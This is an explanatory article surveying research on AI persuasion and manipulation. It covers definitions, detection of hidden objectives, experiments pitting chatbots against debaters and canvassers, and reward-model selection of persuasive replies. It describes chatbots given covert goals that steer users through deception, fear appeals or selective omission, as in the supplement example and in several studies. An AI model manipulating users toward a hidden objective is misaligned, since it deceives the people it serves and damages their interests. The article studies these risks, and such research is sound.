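# AI persuasion and whether societies can detect new forms of manipulation

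## What are persuasion, manipulation and detection?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most research on it concerns chatbots built on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can converse on almost any subject, fitting each reply to what the other person has just written. Researchers have measured how far these chatbots shift people's views on politics, health and money, and whether they can raise donations. Fewer studies have examined whether people talking to a chatbot can tell that it is steering them, and whether anyone else can tell. Both kinds of research depend on definitions that philosophers still dispute.

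Suppose a woman who sleeps badly asks a retailer's chatbot to help her choose between two supplements. Supplement A would suit her better, but the retailer makes more money on supplement B and has instructed the chatbot to steer customers toward B without mentioning the instruction. She is the target, the person whose beliefs or choices someone is trying to change. The instruction is a hidden objective, a goal that someone has given an AI system without its user's knowledge and that may conflict with the user's interests.

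The chatbot could describe B's strengths and weaknesses and let her decide, in which case she would probably buy A. It could say that B has no side effects when it has several, which is deception. It could dwell on what years of poor sleep do to the heart until she is anxious enough to buy whatever it offers. Everything it said could be true, but this approach relies on her fear and has little to do with B's merits. Or it could tell her only true and relevant things about B but leave out that it makes many people groggy in the morning, which would have sent her back to A.

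Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether the reasons it offers are good or bad. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can assess. Lies and scare tactics are clearly manipulation, but it is harder to say whether presenting only selected facts is manipulation or just persuasion.

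*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines the terms in much the same way, with manipulation as a kind of persuasion and deception as a special case of manipulation. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for honest methods. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, gives a practical reason for using the word more broadly: people or systems instructed to change someone's mind tend to mix honest and manipulative methods.

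The word "deliberate" is hard to apply to a language model, because people disagree about whether one has intentions. Jones and Bergen therefore look at behaviour. If a system can produce true answers but selectively produces false ones when its instructions or rewards favour them, they call that strategic deception and leave open what happens inside the system. In the supplement case, the retailer intends to persuade, whether or not the model does. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), an early warning about persuasive AI, drops the requirement of intent, because a system may change beliefs that no one set out to change. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient.

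### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

A long-standing view holds that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked the way people imagine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that this is a demanding standard. Victims of guilt trips and emotional blackmail are still thinking throughout, but most people would call these tactics manipulation.

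A milder version requires only that the influence be hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. This definition fits the supplement chatbot well but fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because people can't miss being subjected to them. It also makes detection harder to study. If manipulation is hidden by definition, influence that people easily notice doesn't count, and a finding that people fail to notice manipulation is partly true by definition. If manipulation is instead defined in terms of deception and weak judgement, experiments can test whether people notice it.

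Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, disputes the idea that manipulation must bypass or subvert reason. In one of his cases, a doctor does not want to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who insists on it. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 per cent do not, and she turns it down. Both statements are true, but the doctor is at least exploiting a known weakness, which is that people tend to react differently to the same odds when the wording changes.

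In another of Gorin's cases, a man has concluded, after long reflection, that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence, hoping that he will kill himself, and the man does. The cousin told no lies and exploited no bias. Gorin concludes that a person can manipulate using only good reasons or sound arguments. One could reply that the cousin is wicked but not manipulative. Under a definition that requires deception or weak judgement, he counts as a manipulator only because he hides his motive. Either way, someone reading a transcript of the conversation would find nothing wrong with it.

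Telling a selective truth falls between the doctor's case and the cousin's. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines a mild form, in which the speaker believes her conclusion and withholds a true fact only because she thinks it would mislead the listener. Breakey still counts this as manipulation unless the listener had a compelling reason to expect the omission. Customers know that salespeople talk up their own products, and jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some things from them, so both can allow for what they are not told. But someone who asks an adviser for help expects to hear all the relevant facts. Breakey accepts that a speaker short of time may have to leave things out, but thinks this excuse stops applying in a long conversation. It therefore hardly applies to a chatbot, which has all the room it needs.

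Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp boundary between persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts as their example. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation is a cluster concept. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of several features it has, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, and no fixed set of them is necessary and sufficient. This looks right for the supplement case. If the customer thought the chatbot was a neutral adviser, it manipulated her by leaving out the grogginess. If a banner had told her that the retailer earns more on B, the same words would look much more like ordinary selling.

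Researchers have no agreed boundary between persuasion and manipulation, so those who want to count manipulation have to count something narrower. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to search conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and invented urgency, but not the omission of relevant facts. Such counts measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative methods. Efficacy is how far those methods change what people believe or do, and it does not necessarily rise with propensity. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers told it to use them, against 8.8 per cent when they gave it only a covert goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced.

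Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. On that reading, a regulator would have to establish the harm or its likelihood as well as the method used.

### What there is to detect, and who could detect it

Detection means recognising one or more of the following:

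- the source: that the words come from an AI system
- the aim: that the system has a hidden objective
- the method: that it is using manipulative means
- the effect: that it has changed what someone believes or does

A person can easily detect one of these without detecting the others. The customer in the supplement case knows the source from the start, because the website labels its adviser a chatbot, but she learns nothing from the label about the retailer's profit. She may come to suspect the aim when the conversation keeps returning to B, yet be unable to identify anything improper in the replies. She may recognise the talk of heart disease as a scare tactic but attribute it to clumsy concern for her health, and so detect the method without the aim. She may also know that she arrived leaning towards A and is leaving with B, but believe that she has simply learned something.

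People do report such partial recognition. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of a warning tool while talking to a manipulative chatbot. One had felt that the chatbot was trying to push them, "but I didn't know how". This participant had detected the chatbot's aim, or something close to it, but not its method. The tool's labels then named the tactics. The chatbot in those trials was fairly blunt, and the researchers made it subtler before running larger experiments with hidden objectives.

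Deception can be difficult to notice even for people who are paying attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants said after a conversation whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were also associated with a feeling of having learned a lot, as strongly as accurate ones were. These findings concern factual errors, which are only one kind of manipulative method and are not always deliberate.

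A person who distrusted everybody would catch every manipulator, so any measure of detection also needs a false-alarm rate, the share of honest communications wrongly flagged as manipulative. Even a low rate matters when manipulation is rare. Suppose 10 in 1,000 conversations are manipulative, and a tool catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will raise about 50 false alarms, so roughly five of every six warnings will be wrong.

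Detection also depends on who is looking. The customer sees only her own conversation. A researcher or regulator with the transcript can check each claim about B against the evidence and notice that the grogginess never came up. An observer who also has the retailer's instructions can read the hidden objective directly. Neither the customer nor an observer can establish the effect from one case, because nobody can observe what she would have bought without the chat.

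A society can sometimes detect more by comparing many cases. If 60 per cent of people who consult the chatbot buy B, compared with 40 per cent of similar people who do not, something in the conversations is influencing customers, even though no individual buyer could say whether the chatbot had influenced her. The comparison does not explain how the influence works. It also requires a group of similar people who have never used the chatbot, which may be hard to find once most people use one. Such comparisons matter most for a novel strategy, meaning a way of influencing people that neither its targets nor those who protect them have learned to recognise. Nobody can identify such a strategy in a transcript, so a change in what large numbers of people believe or do might be the earliest sign of it.

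### How experiments measure persuasion

Persuasion experiments are designed to make that comparison. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot discussing a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statement again.

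Random assignment matters because people who seek out a political argument with an AI may differ from those who avoid one. If chance decides who meets whom, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the conversation. The neutral chat is the control. People's answers drift a little whenever a researcher asks the same question twice, and the control group shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. The result is a percentage-point effect, the average difference on the 0 to 100 scale between people who met a persuader and a comparison group who did not:

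$$\text{effect} = \text{mean final rating (persuader)} - \text{mean final rating (control)}$$

In practice, researchers also adjust for where each person started. For the elite competitive debaters in the study, the effect was 8.3 points. This is an average, so everyone could have moved about 8 points, or one person in ten could have moved about 80 while the rest did not move.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison group. In the experiments behind *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive in conversation than through a single written message, a gain of 41 per cent. That implies an effect of roughly 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. If the comparison group had been people who read the message, the effect of the same conversation would have been about 3 points. Akbulut and colleagues'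 control group read information cards slanted towards one option, so their results show what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. They also report odds ratios (the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another), which cannot be compared directly with percentage points.

None of these figures distinguishes honest persuasion from manipulation. A person moved 10 points by good evidence counts the same as a person moved 10 points by a lie. Claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation, also counts true and false claims alike. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI persuaders made about 37 such claims per conversation when free to write at full length and speed. A large effect is therefore evidence of persuasive strength, but evidence about detection has to come from other sources, such as asking participants what they thought the system was trying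 to do.

Ratings on a scale also measure only what people say they think, and researchers increasingly test what people do as well. In one experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had a neutral chat. But across that research, effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. Prompts telling the AI to give information about the issue were relatively more effective at changing opinions, but had no such advantage in changing behaviour.

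Akbulut and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the supplement case. Participants chose between two invented supplements, one described as more effective but riskier. Some discussed the choice with a chatbot that had a covert goal of promoting one of the two, while others read information cards. Neither supplement was clearly worse, since an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers persuade people to choose something bad for them. Participants could then give up part of their bonus payment for a trial of the supplement they preferred, or ask to consult a health adviser about it. The chatbot instructed to use manipulative cues reversed more people's preferences than the information cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups on either measure of action.

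## Can AI out-persuade skilled humans?

In text conversations about public policy, recent AI systems change people's opinions more than skilled, well-prepared and well-paid human persuaders do. This finding is new. The studies available in May 2025 showed no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans, and it was unclear how chatbots would compare with experts.

### From a draw to a lead over campaign advertisements

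*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that directly compared AI with human persuaders. It used Hedges' g to put the results on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average outcomes divided by the typical spread of individual outcomes. AI's advantage was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

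The studies' results varied more than chance would explain. The models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message, with no conversation. No single factor explained the variation between studies, although the model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82 per cent of it. With only 12 results, several factors together can fit well by chance, so this is weak evidence at most.

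One of the seven studies, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with seven newer models and found that the chatbots were more persuasive. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points. Conversations with four chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the least persuasive of the four raised it more than the video did.

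The researchers had planned a second comparison, on the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement. They used their earlier study's estimate of the advertisement's effect, adjusted for differences between the two samples. This gave 5.9 points for the advertisement, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. A further experiment in November 2025 tested newer models but included no human persuasion. The evidence that AI is more persuasive than an advertisement in the same experiment therefore comes from a single issue.

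The comparison is also unequal, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words in a conversation of seven turns. That difference might not matter to a campaign manager if voters were willing to chat, but it means the result can't show that a chatbot argues better than a person would with the same time and the same chance to reply.

Chatbots have had smaller effects on the choice of a president. In experiments published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the promoted candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Science in Poland reported that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump model moved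 likely Harris voters by 2.3. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, put the larger of these shifts at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Chen and colleagues are wary of such comparisons because the advertising figures come from older experiments with different people in different settings.

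In Lin and colleagues' experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. Probably fewer people had a settled opinion about psychedelics than about Trump. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Their answers moved even though they already knew the system's aim, one of the things a target might need to detect.

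### AI against laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who, unlike an advertisement, could answer objections. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

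The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the pension age and legalising assisted suicide. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to persuade mainly by giving information. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The researchers tried to make the human side as strong as possible. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to persuade strangers, and selected roughly the top tenth. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the policies everyone would argue about. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers.

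| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 a conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 a conversation | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
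| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's average effect across the three experiments was 12.9 points. Its lead over the debaters could plausibly be from 3.1 to 6.1 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain any of the four gaps.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether a few individuals were much more persuasive than the human average by estimating each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The best human, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI in those experiments. Most persuaders held only about a dozen conversations, so the method pulls each estimate towards the group's average and could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were better than AI at the usual statistical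 threshold, whereas chance alone would have produced about 16 if the humans had been as persuasive as AI.

AI led on all ten policies, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was wider among people who started out more opposed to the policy (8.7 points) than among those who started out more favourable (3.7 points). It was also slightly wider among participants who knew less about the subject (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

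The format of these contests favored the AI. Everyone communicated by typing, which is not how canvassers usually work, and the canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament's winners despite their thousands of conversations. The software blocked copying and pasting to prevent people from using a chatbot's text, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Both rules may have slowed the humans down.

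Speech or video might help humans more than it helps AI, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. They also accept that AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the audience already knows and trusts. A doctor or an old friend would have that trust, which the debaters in this study lacked.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

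Board game players have improved by studying the machines that beat them, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuaders could do the same. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool and two four-hour sessions to use it. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, each marked with how much it had persuaded the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a transcript.

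The debaters then argued the same policies again. They wrote messages that were 19 per cent longer and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They reached 9.7 points, the best result of any human group, and AI was still 4.1 points ahead. (Before coaching, AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points within their own experiment. The table gives a smaller lead because it averages AI's performance over all three.)

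The other attempt to close the gap limited the AI's speed and message length. A debater's message in the first experiment averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI persuaders wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to about 51 words. The models were bad at hitting a word count, so the researchers adjusted the instructions every day until the overall average was right.

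When the same models, with the same instructions to inform, had to write at a human pace and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

The models could use far more words than a champion debater, as they always can in an ordinary chat window, so out-persuading one did not show that they could choose better words at equal length. A person could partly make up the difference by preparing long messages in advance and pasting them in, as many campaigns presumably would, but the rules of the experiment did not allow it.

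### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let a model include more facts. When they restricted the AI, the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its persuasive advantage also fell.

Participants' ratings fit this explanation. People who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, and both ratings fell by nearly 12 points. Ratings of how well the partner understood them and how enjoyable the conversation was fell by only about half as much. The restricted AI also seemed more human. The limits seem to have affected the AI's warmth less than its ability to inform people.

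The averages for each group of persuaders, human and AI, also line up closely. Groups that made more claims per conversation changed more minds, and the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences between groups. To see whether anything was left for AI itself to explain, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

$$\text{final rating} = a + b \log(\text{claims}) + c\,(\text{human persuader}) + \text{other factors}$$

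Because of the logarithm, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The remaining difference between human and AI persuaders who make the same number of claims is $c$. It was −0.9 points without the restricted AI in the data and +1.4 points with it, and neither estimate is clearly different from zero. On this analysis, a human who could make 37 claims in 14 minutes would do about as well as the AI.

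That is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because nobody varied the number of claims alone. The restricted AI was slower and briefer as well as less informative. A long, fluent reply that arrives within a second might impress people whatever it contains. An experiment to separate these possibilities would have to keep length and speed the same and change only the number of facts in the messages.

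The coached debaters' results also don't fit neatly with the idea that making more claims makes a speaker more persuasive. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, implies that they went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive. Either extra claims add very little after the first few, or the debaters had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims.

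*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reported that telling a model to persuade with information made it 2.26 points more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But Chen and colleagues used the identical instruction and found no overall gain; it helped some models and hurt others. In their second experiment, GPT-5 raised support for its side by 20.4 points with the plain instruction and 11.0 with the information one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it by 17.4 with the plain instruction and 20.3 with the information one.

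They then had another model, GPT-5.2, rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relation to how much participants' positions shifted. Suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive relation, while openly rebutting the participant's position was associated with smaller shifts. These are only correlations. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative to someone who is already being persuaded, so the suggestion may follow from the persuasion. The two teams' results may also conflict less than they appear to, because one measured how prominent the evidence was and the other counted claims.

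Lin and colleagues forbade some of their chatbots to use facts and evidence, and concluded that information makes AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that a model barred from mentioning facts may just be worse at conversation in general.

Even if claims do drive the effect, they could do so in more than one way. Hölbling and colleagues describe the elaboration likelihood model, a standard theory in psychology that says people can be persuaded by thinking arguments through or by relying on surface cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. Thirty-seven claims might persuade because people weigh them and find them convincing, or because so many facts make the speaker look well informed. In the second case, which is much closer to manipulation, a padded argument would work nearly as well as a sound one. Researchers cannot tell which is happening by counting claims.

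People had little opportunity to check what they read, because a conversation of about 14 minutes contained 37 claims, more than two a minute, and they also had to type replies. Some of the models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders did, and others were far less accurate, so neither accuracy nor inaccuracy alone explains AI's lead.

Outside researchers cannot easily examine the methods either. Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and measurements taken from the rest, but the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, does not let them share the full transcripts. Many contain personal details, and transcripts labelled by persuasiveness could help someone train more persuasive models. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents anyone outside the team from searching the full set of conversations for manipulative tactics.

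### Petitions and donations

The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as voting reform and facial recognition. A signature counted only if the participant entered a name and email address on a separate website and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The models had instructions to persuade people to sign without revealing this aim.

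In the second experiment, a conversation with one of these models raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, compared with 12.8 in the first. All eight strategies the researchers tried worked. Giving information about the issue was the weakest, at 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced 21.2 points, and letting the model freely mix all the methods produced 23.7.

Most of the change in behaviour came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the change in opinion came from people who did not. The chatbots may have mainly prompted supporters to do something they had not got round to doing. A campaign would still pay for that influence, but it is different from converting opponents.

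These experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether AI is better than people at getting others to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment. They hired 18 canvassers, at £140 an hour, from a fundraising firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text for about 10 minutes with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a chatbot that discussed a neutral subject. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

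Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p a person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. An earlier version of the paper, from June 2026, put these figures at 17.2 and 6.4. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

Based on what they had learned from the petition experiments, the researchers told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve rather than rely on facts about the issue. Afterwards, participants rated their partner on seven ways of encouraging people to give. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, including the six it had not been told to use. One of the largest gaps was on commitment escalation, leading someone from small agreements to larger ones, which some people would call manipulative. But these ratings are participants' impressions,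 and people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so the ratings do not establish which methods the AI used.

It is hard to know how far this result extends. The canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, and the donors were giving away pennies they had received minutes earlier. A monthly payment from someone's own account is a bigger decision, and so is a vote. A fundraiser on the street or phone must also first get people to listen, and neither study tested whether AI is any better at that, because both paid participants to sit through the conversation.

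### How long the effects last

Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect in Lin and colleagues' American experiment remained a month later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants, typically 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the third. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

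People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later. Those who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of it than the others. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, and people who answer a survey months later may differ from those who ignore it, so the exact figures are less reliable than the original ones.

How much the fading matters depends on how soon people act. A signature, donation or vote an hour after a conversation still counts, even if the opinion behind it later fades. A government trying to shift a country's views over several years would get little from one conversation per citizen. It might get more from a chatbot that people consult every day, but these experiments measured the lasting effect of only one conversation on each issue or one appeal for money. Whether repeated conversations would sustain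 or increase the effect is still untested.

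## Has AI found ways of persuading that people do not know?

No published experiment clearly shows an AI system changing opinions by a method that people could not already describe. There is good evidence of AI using well-known methods in far larger quantities than a person could. There is also evidence, mostly from simulations, that a system can learn which people a well-known method works on. An unknown method, greater quantity and learned targeting would each be new in a different sense, and each needs different evidence.

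The retailer's chatbot that steers customers towards supplement B might be using a familiar method at a new scale. Any shop assistant can list points in B's favour, but the chatbot can list dozens in a few minutes, and do it for every customer at once. Researchers can test whether scale makes the chatbot more persuasive than a shop assistant by, for example, limiting it to the speed and length of a human sales pitch. If its advantage disappears, scale probably explains it.

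The chatbot might instead combine familiar methods to suit one person. A customer who distrusts drug companies and is about to start a new job might get a story about a small family manufacturer and a remark about first impressions, while the next customer hears about clinical trials. The combination may be new even though each tactic is not. Researchers could test whether the tailoring matters by checking whether a message written for this customer persuades her more than one written for somebody else.

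Or the chatbot might use a method no human has described. Nobody can give a real example, by definition, but one could be an order of topics that makes people more agreeable for reasons no one understands. To confirm that a surprising success came from such a method, researchers would have to show that the messages work again on new people in a randomised experiment, and that their length, facts and known tactics do not explain the effect. Ideally they would then isolate the pattern, which would make the method known, and get the same result by adding it to other messages.

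### How a system could discover a strategy

An AI system can find persuasive methods without a theory of persuasion. It can write many messages, receive a score for how much each one changes a target's mind, and train on the ones that score highest. After enough rounds, the methods that work will be common in its messages, whether or not anyone has identified them. A trick scores as well as a sound argument if it changes the target's mind as much.

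Practising on real people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have an AI system practise on a substitute, usually another model that predicts how a person would respond. The system can then practise thousands of times an hour. But it may learn to exploit quirks of the substitute that people do not share, and what it learns may then fail to persuade humans.

When a customer changes her mind after ten messages, it is also hard to tell from the outcome alone which message persuaded her. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained persuaders on a simulated target and took three measurements of its state after every turn, using the raw scores from which the target model picks its next words. This gave the persuader feedback on each move, not just at the end. A real customer's state can't be measured this way, though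 her replies reveal some of it.

An AI system can only discover ways of persuading that it is able to try. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng et al. (2026) built a persuader that chooses among 27 named strategies, such as appeals to logic or credibility. It could learn a new sequence of these strategies, perhaps one suited to a particular personality, but it could not find a strategy outside the list. A system that writes freely can try far more, although it starts from habits it learned from human text.

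### What happened when researchers rewarded persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) tested several ways of making models more persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

One way was imitation. The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which added only 0.26 points to the persuasive effect and could easily be chance. The other way used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, given everything said so far. At each turn the persuader wrote $k$ candidate replies, with $k$ at least 12 and in the last experiment 20, and sent the one with the highest predicted score $\hat{r}$:

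$$\text{reply sent} = \underset{i=1,\dots,k}{\arg\max}\ \hat{r}(\text{conversation so far},\ \text{candidate}_i)$$

This made two freely available Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The effect of the smaller one, which has 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for choosing between them to matter much.

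The procedure covers only part of the discovery process. The reward model chose among replies that the persuader could already write, and its choices were not used to train the persuader. The researchers also compared only replies written under the same instruction, which they think understates what the technique could achieve. Such a limited search was unlikely to get far from known methods. The Llama replies that the reward model chose contained about one extra factual claim per conversation.

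The instructions came from existing research on political persuasion. They included storytelling, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views at length before arguing). Telling a model to inform people worked best, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling a model to be persuasive.

Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Ten times the computing power in training adds an estimated 1.59 points, and a hundred times adds 3.19. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.50 points. The difference must come from OpenAI's later training, which outsiders cannot inspect. That training could in principle have introduced an unfamiliar method of persuasion, but a more ordinary explanation is that the newer version made more than 25 factual claims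 per conversation when told to inform.

Greater persuasiveness usually came with less accuracy:

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, could be chance | +4.89 |
| Newer GPT-4o in place of the older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
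| Telling the larger Llama model to make facts up, compared with telling it to inform | −0.73, could be chance | −2.51 |

The last row suggests that the inaccuracy was a by-product, since making things up did not help. Across the experiments, false claims had no detectable advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, suggests that a model pressed for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. In the conversations the researchers expected to be most persuasive, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent.

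So the reward mostly produced more of something people already do. Hackenburg and colleagues' later contests with debaters also suggest this, because the AI's lead vanished once it had to write at human speed and length. A trick that works in a few words should have survived that limit, though the test can't rule out one that needs long messages. Still, the evidence for scale is much stronger than for any other kind of novelty.

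### Messages fitted to one person

Marketing researchers have long studied messages tailored to their readers. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an account of work by Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, reports that individualised messages do better than generic ones in existing studies of generative AI. Most of this research matches the message to a single trait, such as openness to new experiences, rather than mixing tactics to suit one person.

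In the experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, some models received the participant's opening rating and her own explanation of it. In the later experiments, some also received nine other facts about her, including her age, education, party and how much she trusted AI. The researchers put this information into the model's instructions, its training data or the reward model. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in any version.

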